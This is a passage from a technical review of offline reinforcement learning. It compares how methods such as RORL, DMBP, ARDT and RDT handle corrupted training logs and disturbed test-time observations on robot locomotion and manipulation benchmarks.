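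## Does robustness to corrupted training data protect against disturbed observations at test time?

In all the tests discussed so far, the finished policy saw accurate states. But a robot that recorded its training data with a noisy joint sensor may still have that sensor after training, so its policy would have to cope with false states both in the training data and in use. Very few experiments corrupt both the training data and the observations at test time.

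### Two different problems

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) distinguishes training-time robustness from testing-time robustness. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) formalizes the test-time problem. The policy receives a disturbed state s̃, in which each number is within ε of its value in the true state s. It chooses its action based on s̃, but the reward depends on s.

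| | Corrupted training data | Disturbed observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of the errors | The log | The policy's input while it acts |
| Share of entries affected | Usually 30% | Usually every step |
| What a remedy has to do | Limit the influence of bad rows | Limit how much a small change in the state changes the action |

Even perfectly repairing the training data would not protect a policy from disturbed observations at test time. Suppose a balancing robot should apply a torque of five times its lean. A method that ignored every corrupted row would learn the correct factor of 5, but a sensor error of 0.1 at test time would still shift the torque by 0.5, as it would for a policy trained on clean data.

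Policies trained on clean data can be very sensitive to observation errors at test time. Yang and Xu trained several algorithms on the clean Hopper medium-replay dataset, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to every observation at test time. CQL's score fell from 96.9 to 47.5. TD3+BC, which maximises Q but adds a behaviour-cloning term, fell from 80.9 to 14.4.

Making the policy as smooth as possible isn't a solution either, because a good policy sometimes has to react sharply, for instance when the Hopper is about to fall.

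### Smoothing the policy and its values

*RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known offline method for disturbed observations. It starts from SAC-N, the plain ensemble that EDAC builds on, with 10 Q-networks, and adds three terms to the loss. For each logged state s, it samples up to 20 nearby states ŝ by changing each standardised number in s by at most a small ε.

- Policy smoothing picks the ŝ at which the policy's distribution over actions differs most from the one at s, and penalises that difference.
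- Value smoothing penalises the difference between Q(ŝ, a) and Q(s, a) for the logged action a. The penalty is four times as large when the nearby state has the higher value.
- An uncertainty penalty lowers the value of the policy's own action at ŝ, in proportion to the networks' disagreement there.

The third term is there because smoothing can spread high values from logged states to unfamiliar ones nearby, some of which may be dangerous.

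Yang, Bai and colleagues trained RORL on clean "medium" logs, with ε between 0.01 and 0.07, and tested it with disturbances of up to 0.3 standard deviations. All the attacks except random noise used the tested agent's policy, and some also used its Q-networks. The table shows scores averaged over the range of disturbance sizes, with EDAC's listed first and RORL's second.

| Disturbance | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
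| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 59.2 → 58.6 | 95.1 → 94.1 | 72.2 → 84.8 |
| Largest change in action, best of 50 samples | 44.5 → 49.5 | 68.3 → 91.0 | 69.7 → 78.4 |
| Largest change in action, gradient search | 33.0 → 38.0 | 37.2 → 56.9 | 45.5 → 53.9 |
| Lowest Q, best of 50 samples | 38.1 → 43.5 | 62.1 → 71.0 | 38.3 → 51.5 |
| Lowest Q, gradient search | 25.0 → 28.2 | 35.9 → 43.3 | 23.7 → 34.7 |

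RORL beats EDAC under every deliberate attack, but with random noise EDAC does just as well on two of the three robots. EDAC scored 95.1 on Walker2d with random noise at test time, but about zero when it was trained on a log in which random noise had altered 30% of the states. The two tests used different logs, and the training noise was larger, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, EDAC can evidently tolerate false states at test time even though it fails completely when trained on a log that contains them.

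On Walker2d, smoothing matters less to RORL's performance than the uncertainty penalty does. Removing the penalty lowered RORL's average score over the five kinds of disturbance from 71.2 to 45.2, while removing policy smoothing lowered it only to 65.3 and removing value smoothing only to 68.7. On HalfCheetah, RORL did not need the penalty.

Smoothing is also hard to transfer to other algorithms. When Yang, Bai and colleagues added it to EDAC, EDAC performed slightly better under large disturbances but worse overall. Smoothing improved IQL slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly changed its performance on HalfCheetah. Adding the same smoothing terms to RIQL may therefore not be enough to make it robust to both corrupted training data and disturbed observations.

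SAC-N failed in most of the settings that Ye and colleagues tried, so RORL itself would probably do badly if trained on corrupted data. Its value smoothing could make this worse by spreading the value learned from a corrupted sample to nearby states.

### Cleaning the observation first

Yang and Xu leave the policy unchanged and denoise each observation before the policy uses it. Their diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) estimates the true state from the noisy one, the previous action and its own estimates of earlier states. It makes 50 estimates in parallel and averages them.

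Each estimate becomes an input to the next, so errors could build up over an episode. Yang and Xu therefore train the denoiser by running it for several consecutive steps on its own outputs, instead of always supplying the true past states.

On Hopper medium-replay with noise of 0.10, DMBP raised CQL's score from 47.5 to 89.1 and TD3+BC's from 14.4 to 71.9, both fairly close to their clean scores. It also raised RORL's from 85.9 to 103.2. Policies trained on expert data recovered less. With the same noise, CQL trained on Hopper expert data rose from 24.3 to 48.8, compared with 109.1 without noise. Expert data covers fewer postures, so the denoiser may have little relevant training data once the robot strays from its usual gait.

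*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that DMBP relies on true initial states, and that users have to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and scale of noise.

Liu and colleagues add that DMBP assumes clean training data. Their own method, ADG, can't simply replace DMBP at test time, because it also uses the five steps after a state, which a running robot hasn't recorded yet. One could restore the training data with ADG before training DMBP on it, but DMBP would then also learn from any corrupted states that ADG missed.

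### An adversary that acts in the environment

Some disturbances change what happens to the agent instead of what it observes. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary that takes its own actions, such as an opponent in a board game or a force that pushes against a robot's motors.

An ordinary decision transformer copies actions from episodes with high returns, but some of those returns may be high only because the adversary in the logged data played badly. The adversarially robust version (ARDT) replaces each return-to-go with an estimate of the return if the adversary chose the most harmful response in that data and the agent then acted well. It estimates this with expectile regression, as IQL does, but weights the regression towards low outcomes.

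In robot tests with eight adversaries, ARDT had a higher worst-case return than the ordinary decision transformer in eight of nine settings. On one Hopper dataset, the worst-case return was 112 for the decision transformer and 478 for ARDT. The higher figure is still only about 15 on the normalised scale, and results varied widely between runs. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to games with random transitions, which Tang and colleagues had left for later work.

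ARDT's training could conflict directly with robustness to corrupted data. In its usual setting, its loss penalizes an estimate that is too high 99 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. In the earlier example of ten near-identical rows, nine with a target of 100 and one with −400, Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 99.9, while ARDT's regression gives about −358. The rows don't show whether the −400 came from a strong opponent's reply or from a corrupted reward. In the first case, ARDT's estimate is the useful one, but in the second, ARDT would avoid a good action.

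### Training and test errors together

Xu and colleagues ran the only experiment that clearly combines corrupted training data with disturbed test observations. They trained several algorithms on logs with their usual mixed random corruption, then disturbed the trained policies' observations by up to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. They also tested the policies without disturbances for comparison. Each disturbance was either random or chosen from 50 samples as the one that changed the policy's action most. They used the Kitchen and Adroit tasks and left locomotion for later work.

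RDT stayed stable even when the disturbance reached 0.5. The ordinary decision transformer and RIQL lost a lot of performance as the disturbances grew, and RORL failed. RDT also did best when only the states, only the actions or only the rewards had been corrupted during training. Xu and colleagues report these results as curves without a table, so the exact differences are hard to state.

They plausibly blame RORL's failure on the corrupted data, but the logs were also very small. UWMSG, which also relies on an ensemble, scored about zero on nearly all of these tasks even when only the rewards were corrupted, so RORL might have failed on clean logs of this size too. If its policy never learned the task, we can't tell from the experiment whether smoothing would have protected it.

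The deliberate disturbances were also fairly mild. Xu and colleagues chose them against a separately trained IQL policy, so they weren't the most harmful for RDT. They may have been closer to the worst case for RIQL, which is a version of IQL. In the RORL tests, replacing the most harmful of 50 sampled disturbances with one found by gradient search cut RORL's own Walker2d score from 91.0 to 56.9. The most harmful of 50 samples is probably even further from the worst case on Kitchen, where a state has 60 numbers.

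Disturbance sizes are also hard to compare across these papers. Yang, Bai and colleagues standardise the states before disturbing them, Yang and Xu use raw units, and Xu and colleagues don't specify which they use. RDT's stability at 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it withstands more noise than RORL did at 0.3.

More recent work has mostly studied the two problems separately. In He and colleagues' study, the agent continues training online but still acts on true states. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) addresses disturbed actions during execution. It argues that offline training can't prepare a policy for them unless the dataset already contains such cases, so it uses online training instead. Xu and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published test of a fixed policy against both corrupted training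 data and disturbed observations.

### Why RDT may cope with both

Embedding dropout is the part of RDT most likely to help both during training and at test time, because it discourages the network from relying heavily on any one feature. A false state distorts the features whether it comes from the training data or from a sensor at test time.

Redundant features within a single state don't help much, because the network computes all of them from the same noisy numbers. Features from other time steps are more useful. RDT reads 20 steps at a time, and if each step has its own random error, a policy that uses several steps can partly average the errors out. Dropout may encourage the policy to do this. The ordinary decision transformer also reads 20 steps, but its performance still declines, so access to the history isn't enough.

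RDT's treatment of corrupted actions could also help. Suppose two logged states are 0.1 apart and call for the same action, but corruption has shifted one of the actions by 0.8. A network that memorises both actions has to change its output by 0.8 between the two states, so a disturbance of 0.1 at test time could change its action by the same amount. Gaussian weighting and data correction reduce the corrupted action's influence on training, so the policy's output can vary less between the two states.

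Xu and colleagues didn't remove these components one at a time in the disturbed tests, so it isn't known which of them matters there.

### Can noisy training states act as augmentation?

Data augmentation trains a network on deliberately altered copies of its inputs to make it less sensitive to such changes. A dataset with corrupted states might have the same effect by accident, since it pairs noisy states with the actions that were right for the true states.

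A linear policy with a single standardised input shows roughly how large this effect is. If the noise in the training inputs has variance v, ordinary regression shrinks the fitted slope to 1/(1 + v) of its true value. The benchmark's corruption adds uniform noise of up to one standard deviation to 30% of rows, which gives v = 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, so the slope falls to 91%. For uniform disturbances of up to 0.5 standard deviations at every test step, the slope with the smallest average squared error is 92% of the true one. In this simple case, training on the corrupted data would give the policy close to the best slope for disturbances of that size.

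Neural networks may gain much less. Augmentation draws new noise each time, but a corrupted row never changes, so a large network can memorise it. The noise is also at least 14 times as large as the shifts that RORL trains with, so the logged action may be wrong for the altered state. In value learning, the altered state is also paired with a reward and a next state that belong to the original state. In the combined experiment, RIQL and the decision transformer trained on noisy states, and their performance still declined.

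Even deliberate data augmentation has given limited protection against disturbed observations. Yang, Bai and colleagues added S4RL, a method that trains on altered copies of the logged states, to PBRL, an ensemble method with an uncertainty penalty. This made PBRL slightly more robust on Walker2d but hardly changed its robustness on HalfCheetah. They argue that S4RL does not lower the inflated value estimates that can arise at the altered states.

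A direct test would train the same algorithm on a clean log and on one with corrupted states, then disturb both policies' observations by increasing amounts. If the noisy states act as augmentation, the second policy should score lower without disturbance but lose less as the disturbance grows. Xu and colleagues' runs come close to this test because the logs with only corrupted rewards contain clean states. However, Xu and colleagues compare different algorithms trained on the same kind of log, rather than how quickly one algorithm's performance declines after training on different kinds.
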